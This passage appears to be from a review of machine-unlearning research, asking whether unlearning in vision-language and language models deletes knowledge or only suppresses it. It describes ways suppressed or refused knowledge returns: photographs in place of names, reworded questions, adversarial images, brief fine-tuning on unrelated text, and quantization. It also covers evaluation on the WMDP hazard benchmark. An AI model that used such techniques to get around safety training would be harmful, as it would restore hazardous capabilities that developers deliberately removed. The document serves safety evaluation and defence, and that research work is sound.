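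The study then varied the unlearning and test inputs independently. The table shows accuracy before and after NPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Of the four methods tested, NPO lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts the most.

| Unlearned with | Asked with | Facts to forget | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| Text | Picture | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% |
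| Pictures and text | Picture | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| Pictures and text | Text | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% |

If text-only training had damaged the facts themselves, beyond the point where the two routes join, accuracy on picture questions should have fallen by about the same proportion as accuracy on written ones:

$$82.6\times\frac{49.8}{85.1}\approx 48.3$$

After text-only training with the strongest of the four methods, accuracy on picture questions about the entities the model was meant to forget fell only to 71.0 per cent. The model lost 14 per cent of its earlier accuracy on these entities and 15 per cent on the ones it was meant to remember. The results therefore show no targeted forgetting on picture questions, and the drop may not be forgetting at all.

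Unlearning with pictures transferred better to text than the reverse. It lowered accuracy on written questions by 26 per cent for the targeted facts and 15 per cent for the others, so some of the targeted forgetting did transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same asymmetry with all four methods and in a model with 32 billion parameters.

One example is Taylor Swift's birthplace, West Reading in Pennsylvania. After text-only unlearning with NPO, the model answered the written question by saying it didn't know the exact location. When it was shown a photograph of her, it answered "West Reading".

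Rewording questions or asking them indirectly also brought back some facts. After text-only NPO, the model correctly answered 49.8 per cent of the original written questions and 55.6 per cent of the reworded ones. Two-step questions start from the entity and go through a second fact, such as which state a singer's birthplace is in. Accuracy on these fell from 69.7 to 53.1 per cent, a smaller proportional loss than on direct questions.

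UNLINK-VL has no control model that never learned about these entities. A model can guess some answers, such as a politician's nationality from a name, so we can't say how close 45 or 50 per cent is to complete forgetting. The comparison between the two routes is less affected, because both versions of a question have the same answer.

### Traces inside the model, and brief fine-tuning

Patil and colleagues looked for deleted facts in LLaVA-1.5's internal activations as well as in its answers. Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 questions about pictures, on facts the model learned in its original training. They deleted answers with small edits to one layer of the language model and counted a fact as recovered if the right answer was among 20 guesses.

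When a method only lowered the answer's probability, rewording the question recovered 39.0 per cent of the deleted facts, changing the picture recovered 32.0 per cent, and doing both recovered 45.5 per cent. Reading the model's internal activations recovered 30.0 per cent. The best method, which also trained the answer out of the intermediate layers, lowered recovery to 15.7 per cent when both the question and the picture were changed, and to 3.6 per cent from the activations.

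They then fine-tuned the edited models on random, unrelated data and examined the activations again. Recovery rose from 30.0 to 41.2 per cent for the first method and from 3.6 to 12.1 per cent for the best one. Unrelated data shouldn't teach the deleted answers, so the increase suggests that the edits had left some of the deleted information in the models. A control would strengthen this evidence, because fine-tuning might also improve a model's guesses about facts it never knew, and twenty guesses is generous when many of the answers are common words.

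Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, could recover knowledge of three celebrities, out of ten, that it had been made to forget. They tried prompts with related context and two kinds of further training, and concluded that current unlearning methods often hide knowledge without fully removing it. Training on the forgotten celebrities' photographs provides the weakest evidence for this, because the examples include the missing names and could teach them to the model again. The other kind of training used different but related data, so new learning is a less likely explanation for any recovery.

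### When unlearning in text does carry over

Chakraborty and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tried to stop models from producing harmful answers. They trained only the language model, using only text. Their loss made the harmful answer to each request less likely and a refusal more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. On a set of hostile requests that combined pictures with text, the share of harmful answers from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7 to 7.5 per cent, and on another set it fell from 37.5 to 1.8 per cent.

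They found that unlearning with pictures had no benefit over unlearning with text and took up to six times as much computation. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the unlearning with pictures used the narrower of two image datasets. After it, 28.5 per cent of answers to the first set of requests were still harmful. Ordinary refusal training left 61.1 per cent harmful when it used the same dataset, but only 7.9 per cent when it used the broader one. The choice of data may have mattered more than the choice between text and pictures.

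Balaji and colleagues confirmed the transfer from text to images in all three models they tested. After text-only unlearning, fewer than 0.5 per cent of the answers to harmful image requests were unsafe, according to a safety classifier. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. After unlearning with images, LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 13.9 per cent of written requests, IDEFICS to 9.7 per cent and InstructBLIP to 2.8 per cent. The test had only 72 written requests, so those figures represent ten, seven and two answers.

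Balaji and colleagues cut the ten unsafe answers to one by training only the parts of LLaVA that most affected transfer. They suggest that InstructBLIP transferred best because all visual information passes through its 32 vectors, which unlearning can easily change.

These results are the opposite of those in UNLINK-VL, where unlearning with pictures transferred better than unlearning with text. Dontsov and colleagues argue that Chakraborty and colleagues conflate safety training with data removal, which can make unlearning look better than it is.

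The difference in targets can explain why both findings hold. Safety training uses many different requests that share a kind of content and end in similar refusals. A language model can learn a general rule from them, which will also apply to a picture that leads the model to the same content. In text-only training to delete facts about Taylor Swift, every example contains her name, so the model can meet the training objective by changing how it responds to the name. A photograph of her may then still lead the model to the facts.

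In UNLINK-VL, training the model to answer "I don't know" about the chosen entities cut its accuracy on written questions by 38 per cent but on picture questions by only 12 per cent. This is evidence against a simple rule that refusals transfer to images and deletions don't. The breadth of the target therefore seems to matter more than the type of training. Researchers could test this by training one model to decline all questions about birthplaces and another to decline them only for 250 people, then asking both models about birthplaces using photographs. If breadth matters more, the first model's refusals should transfer much better.

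In further tests by Balaji and colleagues, adversarial images brought back much of the behaviour that text-only unlearning had suppressed, so good transfer from text to images isn't evidence of removal either.

### Declining to name people in photographs

Developers of commercial models often train them not to identify people from their faces. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4V (2023), the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reports that the model refused more than 98 per cent of identification requests in internal tests and that its accuracy fell to 0 per cent. As with the refusals to identify speakers in GPT-4o, these figures describe the model's answers. A refusal doesn't count as a correct identification, so accuracy would be close to zero even if the network recognised every face.

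In 2024 Anthropic published a system prompt that instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to respond as if it were completely face blind. An instruction like this changes only the model's input, so it can't remove face recognition from the weights.

Vision-language models can recognise well-known faces without special training. Lin and colleagues chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, could each identify correctly in more than 400 photographs. Much larger models trained on similar data probably have the same ability, including those that decline to identify people.

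FIUBench measures this more directly, using invented people. Ma and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about 20 faces. Its answers then contained 6.9 per cent of the private keywords, compared with 13.3 per cent for the control, but its membership inference score was 64.2, compared with the control's 12.3. They conclude that the model had learned to refuse without forgetting.

That conclusion is plausible, but the score may overstate the evidence for it. The score averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words in an answer, and the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the recorded answer or the model's own. A model trained to give a few stock refusals will assign them very high probabilities. If the researchers scored the model's own answers, a high score could reflect those probabilities and provide no information about the private details.

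In the UnLOK-VQA experiments, Patil and colleagues tested deletion directly by searching for the answer itself. After they trained LLaVA-1.5 to give an empty reply such as "I don't know", the right answer was still among 20 guesses drawn from the model's activations for 77.7 per cent of the facts. When they lowered the answer's probability directly instead, the figure was 30.0 per cent. Rewording the question and changing the picture recovered 78.9 per cent of the answers after refusal training, so the refusals also failed to cover variations on the original request.

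Those facts concern objects and places more than faces, and the edits were much smaller than a company's post-training. OpenAI's refusals probably generalise to new wordings far better than these edits do. But none of these experiments is evidence that training a model to decline also removes the knowledge it would have used to answer. Outsiders can't check this in GPT-4V or Claude because they can't examine the models' activations.

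### Losing a refusal and regaining a fact

When companies fine-tune a vision-language model for a harmless purpose, such as reading invoices, they can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that turning a chat model into a vision-language model can make it forget its earlier safety training. They attribute part of the problem to harmful examples in the image training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of harmless data.

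Patil and colleagues come closer by fine-tuning on unrelated data. In the model trained to give empty replies, this raised recovery of the deleted answers from the activations from 77.7 to 81.7 per cent. The increase was small because most of the answers were already recoverable. In the model with the most thorough deletion, recovery more than tripled but remained far lower than in the first model. These figures measure traces of the answers, not how often the models still declined to give them.

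A test of fine-tuning should report refusals and knowledge separately. Let $q$ be the share of requests the model refuses and $a$ its accuracy on the ones it answers. The accuracy over all requests is

$$A=(1-q)\,a$$

Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 requests to name someone in a photograph, and after training on invoices it refuses only 40. If it names 54 of the other 60 people correctly, $a$, its accuracy on the requests it answers, is 0.9. It can't have learned those names from the invoices, so they must have been in its weights while it was refusing. If it names only three correctly, $a$ is 0.05, and the model refuses less often but has shown little ability to recognise anyone. Overall accuracy rises in both cases, from at most 2 per cent to 54 per cent in the first and 3 per cent in the second.

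For an unlearned fact, the relevant change is in $a$. A model that goes from answering the question wrongly to answering it correctly has regained the fact, even if its refusal rate stays the same. The refusal rate and $a$ can also change together, because unlearning sometimes produces something that looks like a refusal, as in the answer about Taylor Swift's birthplace. Giving a control model the same fine-tuning would show how many correct answers come from guessing. Researchers should also compare $a$ on the same photographs before and after fine-tuning, since a model may first stop refusing questions about the people it recognises most easily.

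## Language models: tests that try to bring unlearned knowledge back

In relearning tests on speech, image and vision-language models, the fine-tuning may teach the ability again instead of recovering it. Researchers who work with text can avoid this problem more easily because they can divide a model's knowledge into separate facts, score its answers automatically, and train small models from scratch as controls. Their experiments are the most careful available on whether unlearning deletes knowledge or hides it. Two of the unlearning methods they tested come much closer to removal than the rest.

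### WMDP and RMU

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it, so the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* cover closely related material, and experts removed any they considered sensitive. An early version has 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The developers kept 122 of the sensitive biology questions private and found that models scored about as well on them as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

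Li and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method that changes a model's internal activations. Their early version pushed the activations in a direction computed from prompts about novices and experts. Later papers test a form called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which uses a random direction $u$ instead. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at a chosen layer for a text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. With a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R$, RMU minimises

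$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

The first term replaces the activations for hazardous text with a meaningless signal of size $c$, and the second keeps the activations for other text unchanged. Training adjusts only a few layers, so anything stored in the other layers remains. Ren and colleagues class RMU among the methods designed only to suppress knowledge.

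RMU works well when judged only by the model's answers to the test questions. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 64.3 to 30.4 per cent on the biology questions and from 44.7 to 27.1 per cent on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell by less than one percentage point.

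Early robustness tests were also encouraging. Li and colleagues trained probes on the activations of models unlearned with the first version of their method, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts on a larger model, using one question from each of two subjects. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned one. They concluded that the method does more than superficially hide the information.

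However, a probe is a weak test of RMU. It reads the activations, which RMU scrambles, but the facts are in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes fail to find the hazardous answers in RMU models, even though people have extracted those answers with handwritten prompts.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

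Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the training data reflected this. If unlearning fully removed the date, the model would end up with the same weights in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Write $Y$ for the answer to a question, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method. Removal then means

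$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts:

1. They collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They split the facts at random into five parts and retrain the model on four of them.
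4. They test the model on the fifth part, which the retraining left out.

Each part has 157 questions, so the retraining uses 628. Unlearning uses facts written as prose, while retraining and testing use multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

Suppose a model has unlearned the founding years of five organisations, and someone retrains it on four of them. The retraining can make the model answer questions about founding years again, but the four years contain no information about the fifth. If the model now gives the fifth year correctly, that year must still have been in its weights.

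The design also simplifies the cost ratio from the opening section. A control model that never learned the facts should fail the test no matter how long it trains on the other four parts. The control's cost therefore has no finite value, and any clear recovery in the unlearned model points to suppression.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger ran most of their tests on Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in its version with 8 billion parameters. They compared RMU with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and with training on wrong answers. Three of their sets contained facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from separate MMLU subjects, and WMDP questions with most of the overlap taken out. They report the result as a ratio:

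$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for the fifth part. Among runs that kept at least 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on other material, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent for every method on all three sets. Unlearning more forcefully didn't prevent recovery. Even when RMU had reduced the model's accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent, retraining restored much of its accuracy on the years.

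The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 65 per cent, 88 per cent recovery would mean a score of about 57 per cent. Guessing alone would earn 25 points, and subtracting these from both scores leaves 32 of the original 40, or 80 per cent, which is still most of the knowledge.

A fourth set consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model. For this set they ran a true control, in which a model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on four of the five parts and scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth. That is slightly above chance, but it is the best of several runs, which tends to inflate a score.

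RMU again failed on the birthdays. For the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. This may mean almost no recovery, because a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 25 to 32 per cent if the original model knew nearly every birthday. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a more superficial way that is easier to reverse. Unlearning may therefore look more robust on benchmarks that first teach a model about invented people, as several for vision-language models do, than it is for facts from the original training.

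The three sets of real facts had no such control. A model that was never trained on text about a particular war might still guess its decade from the wording of the question, and retraining on other years could improve such guesses. This is less of a concern for MMLU, because training on chemistry questions shouldn't teach a model the answers to business questions.

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model in which they had deliberately hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the facts were still in the model. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case. It might miss facts if an unlearning method had hidden each one in a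 different part of the network.

The design is of limited use for voice copying because it needs items that give no information about one another, and a skill can't be divided into such items. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

### Recovery from text that contains no answers

Retraining on part of a forget set requires someone to have that part. McKinney and colleagues tried text that had nothing to do with it. Their paper proposes an unlearning method, K-FADE, that changes the weights $\theta$ in steps of the form

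$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,G^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_F$ is the direction that most reduces the probability of the unwanted text, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The matrix $G$ estimates how much each weight change would alter the model's output on the retain set, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the changes that would alter that output most. K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP scores about as much as RMU did, but changed its answers to ordinary instructions only a little over half as much.

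The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 200 steps, which restored nearly all of their accuracy on the biology questions. For RMU and another earlier method, ELM, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore the original scores. K-FADE held up better against training on Wikipedia text but not against training on related biology papers, and McKinney and colleagues say it doesn't protect models whose weights are public. General articles are very unlikely to teach a model the answers to specialist questions in 200 steps, so most of the answers must already have been in the weights. Erased faces similarly returned when image generators were trained on pictures of other people.

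A company that keeps its weights private can renew the suppression after each round of fine-tuning with little computation. It can store the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it again each time. In the tests, this lowered the biology scores again, most of all with K-FADE, and even for models that had been trained on the forget set itself.

McKinney and colleagues argue that how close a model gets to random guessing on WMDP is a poor measure of unlearning, and that benchmarks should also test resistance to limited fine-tuning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP questions, with RMU as a baseline.

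The BLUR benchmark concluded that training on harmless text revives forgotten answers more effectively when the text is closer to the forgotten topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless Latin filler worked about as well as text about the books.

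They then separated topic from sentence form, using an existing benchmark called TOFU with 200 invented authors. A model unlearned ten of them, and the test was whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. One set of fine-tuning examples asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. To measure similarity of form between two sentences, they counted the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

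$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The examples about the same authors scored 0.23 for similarity to the test questions, and the examples with the same wording scored 0.45. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set brought back no names, however long it ran, but fine-tuning on the second brought names back after a few updates. Only the first set contained the forgotten names, in questions such as where a given author was born. A model that had lost an invented name could hardly guess it in full, so new learning is a poor explanation for the recovery.

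The result suggests that gradient ascent had mainly taught the model not to answer questions of a certain form, and that fine-tuning on the same form reversed this. It may also help explain Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates, because their retraining questions had the same format as their test questions. To address this, Yoon and colleagues rewrote the forget set in many forms before unlearning, which made forgetting faster and recovery from harmless text weaker. The rewriting could work by altering the stored fact or by suppressing the answer for a wider range of questions, and these fine-tuning tests alone can't distinguish between the two.

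Compressing a model can also undo unlearning, without any training. *Quantization* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that quantization alone reverses the effect of unlearning. Rounding could explain this. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.47 and quantization rounds to the nearest half, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost.

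Compression adds no data, so the model can't learn the missing facts from it. This makes compression even better than retraining on other facts at separating recovery from new learning. People who run open models on their own computers routinely compress them, so suppressed knowledge may return without anyone trying to restore it. However, an unlearning method could pass this test by making larger changes to the weights without removing the knowledge.

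### Evidence from inside the network

If unlearning deletes a fact, the parts of the network that produced the answer should contribute less to it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, checked this for individual neurons, by which they mean single values in a layer's output. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A_i=h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

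where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation. A positive value means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative value means it makes the answer less likely. The usual unlearning methods reduced the positive influences somewhat but increased the negative ones by more. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible *spurious unlearning neurons*. The original sources of the answer are still active, and other neurons now counteract them.

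To prevent this, they added a penalty during unlearning that keeps negative influences from growing. They compared this method, SSIUU, with others on facts about real celebrities, using a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama that originally answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. After unlearning, they retrained each model on a tenth or three-tenths of the forgotten facts, or on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows accuracy after retraining on the forgotten facts that were not in the retraining data. Before retraining, this accuracy was zero.

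| Unlearning method | After a tenth of the facts | After three-tenths | After ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Yang and colleagues put the level of random guessing at about 33 per cent on this test, so the last column provides little evidence of recovery for this model. But on a Qwen model of the same size, gradient ascent clearly failed, with 63.6 per cent after the ordinary instructions. SSIUU is gradient difference plus the penalty, which cut recovery from 48.1 to 14.8 per cent in the first column. This supports the account of hiding neurons better than the influence scores alone do, since those only estimate what each neuron does. But NPO did nearly as well on Llama without the penalty, so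 preventing negative influence isn't the only way to make recovery harder.

Rupa and Andy looked for traces of memorised passages. A probe that separates one memorised text from one other text may only detect differences in wording. They therefore trained probes on several memorised passages and rewritten versions of them, then tested the probes on a held-out passage. In a small test model, the probes still classified every passage correctly after each of five unlearning methods.

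A perfect score doesn't show that the model can still produce the passage. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction the probe relied on from one layer of another model, that model still recited the memorised texts almost as before, so the trace and the recitation seem to depend on partly different things. A network with random weights also produced a signal more than half as strong as the trained network's, so some of the signal comes from the network's design.

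Rupa and Andy also found that a probe can wrongly suggest that unlearning has worked. Unlearning can reverse a probe's predictions, so that it labels nearly every memorised passage as new and nearly every new one as memorised. Its accuracy then falls towards zero, which looks like successful erasure, although flipping its labels would make it almost perfect. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

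### Models too damaged to relearn

A model can resist relearning because the knowledge is gone or because it can no longer learn or answer much of anything. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods in a way that exposes the second case. They estimated how sensitive the model's error on a given text is to each weight, then measured how much the pattern of sensitivities changed after unlearning. They repeated this for the forget set, closely related text that the model should still handle, and general text from Wikipedia. A targeted method should change the pattern most for the forget set and hardly at all for the Wikipedia text.

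On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and WMDP as the target, RMU changed the pattern by 7.1 per cent on the forget set and 0.2 per cent on general text. Gradient ascent changed it by 4.2 per cent on the forget set and 15.3 per cent on general text. Gradient ascent also raised the model's *perplexity* on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, about a thousandfold.

The researchers then gave 11 of the models the same limited relearning. RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten questions, and a variant of it regained 30. Gradient ascent and two other methods that had wrecked the model regained between 0 and 1.2 points. Judged by recovery alone, these three would rank as the most secure of the methods that had lowered the scores.

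Methods that had barely lowered accuracy also showed almost no recovery, because there was almost nothing to recover. A relearning result should therefore be reported with the accuracy before unlearning, the accuracy just after it, and the model's performance on unrelated material. Ataee and Triantafillou's other figures give rough estimates of the first two for RMU. If the wrecked models were guessing at 25 per cent, the original model must have scored about 56 per cent, and RMU had lowered that by about 27 points. On these estimates, relearning restored essentially all of the loss.

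A test can also miss knowledge that remains in a model's internal features. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2026) unlearned whole classes in image classifiers, and ordinary fine-tuning on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore them. But the networks' internal features still grouped images of the forgotten class together. Ha and colleagues restored accuracy on the class to about its original level by comparing the features of new images with the average features of a few examples.

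That result especially needs a control, because Dehghani and colleagues' retrained classifiers could often pick out a class they had never been trained on. Clustering alone therefore doesn't prove that a network has retained knowledge of a class. Ha and colleagues' experiment does still show that resistance to one kind of relearning is little evidence of resistance to another.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

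A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching the model the unwanted facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without documents about the biology that WMDP covers. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. The stricter of their two filters discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4 per cent of the main training data. For the more lenient filter, they had a small classifier review the flagged documents from the final stage's training data and put back the ones it approved. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

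O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards added after training typically fail within a few hundred steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards tested in the study.

By the definitions used here, a filtered model is closer to a control than to a case of removal, because it never had the knowledge. Its resistance shows roughly what removal would look like. That resistance is limited, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion each model trained on, and a model can still learn a subject it has missed. Filtering makes the knowledge as hard to restore as it would be to teach from scratch, and no method that leaves a model able to learn can be expected to make it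 harder.

A developer also has to choose which subject to filter out before training begins, and can't apply the filter to an existing model. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that performed well below the best of their size, and trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining data.

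### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start with an experiment that separates a model's behaviour from its knowledge. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

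The researchers next trained both models on Korean. The bilingual model learned it much faster than the control, although the two had behaved almost identically beforehand. A third model, which began with random weights and was trained to match the control in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the control. A second set of experiments, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result. The original weights must have kept traces of the lost abilities that didn't appear in the models' outputs.

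This suggested using *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. A developer can first apply an ordinary unlearning method, which only suppresses the unwanted ability, and then distil the result into a student that starts with random weights. The student learns from the teacher's outputs and has no access to any knowledge left in the teacher's weights. In the tests, such students relearned the ability far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

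How well a student model resists relearning depends on its teacher. In the arithmetic tests, a teacher unlearned with RMU still answered 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division questions correctly, and its score on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62 per cent. A better teacher scored 1.3 per cent and 80 per cent on the same two sets of questions, and its student resisted relearning better.

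Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta'=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which discards them. More damage requires more computation but gives more resistance. At its strongest setting, this method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. For a frontier model, even 60 per cent of a full training run would be extremely expensive, although developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step before distillation.

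Most of this evidence comes from models with about 100 million parameters and from abilities that are easy to separate, such as two languages. Lee and colleagues also report better resistance on WMDP, where the boundary between wanted and unwanted knowledge is less clear. In Rupa and Andy's experiment, a probe still reached 92 per cent accuracy on a model distilled from a teacher that had never memorised the text. But this student apparently started from the old weights rather than from random ones. If so, the result agrees with the first experiment on Korean and does not contradict Lee and colleagues.

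### When the missing information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lacked the dangerous facts but could still use them when they appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. The filter had removed documents on one subject, and the models had learned from the remaining documents how to read a passage and answer questions about it. Adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on harmful text helped against this. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

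For a developer who wants to keep certain facts out of a model, this is a partial failure, because the user still has to find the material. For a skill such as voice copying, the input always supplies the missing information. Filtering out one person's recordings would therefore achieve as little as retraining a speech model without a speaker's recordings did, and filtering out the skill itself would require discarding nearly all natural speech.

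The arithmetic experiment is more relevant to voices than the tests on facts. In multiplication, the input supplies the numbers and the weights supply the procedure, so Lee and colleagues left a skill behind, at least in a very small model. A speech developer could try the same thing by distilling an assistant that keeps to one voice into a fresh network. The teacher's replies would contain only that voice, so little in the training would push the student to learn to copy others. But the student might still learn to keep its own voice steady by continuing whatever voice came before. To test whether the copying skill was gone, the developer could repeat the comparison that Lee and colleagues made for Korean.
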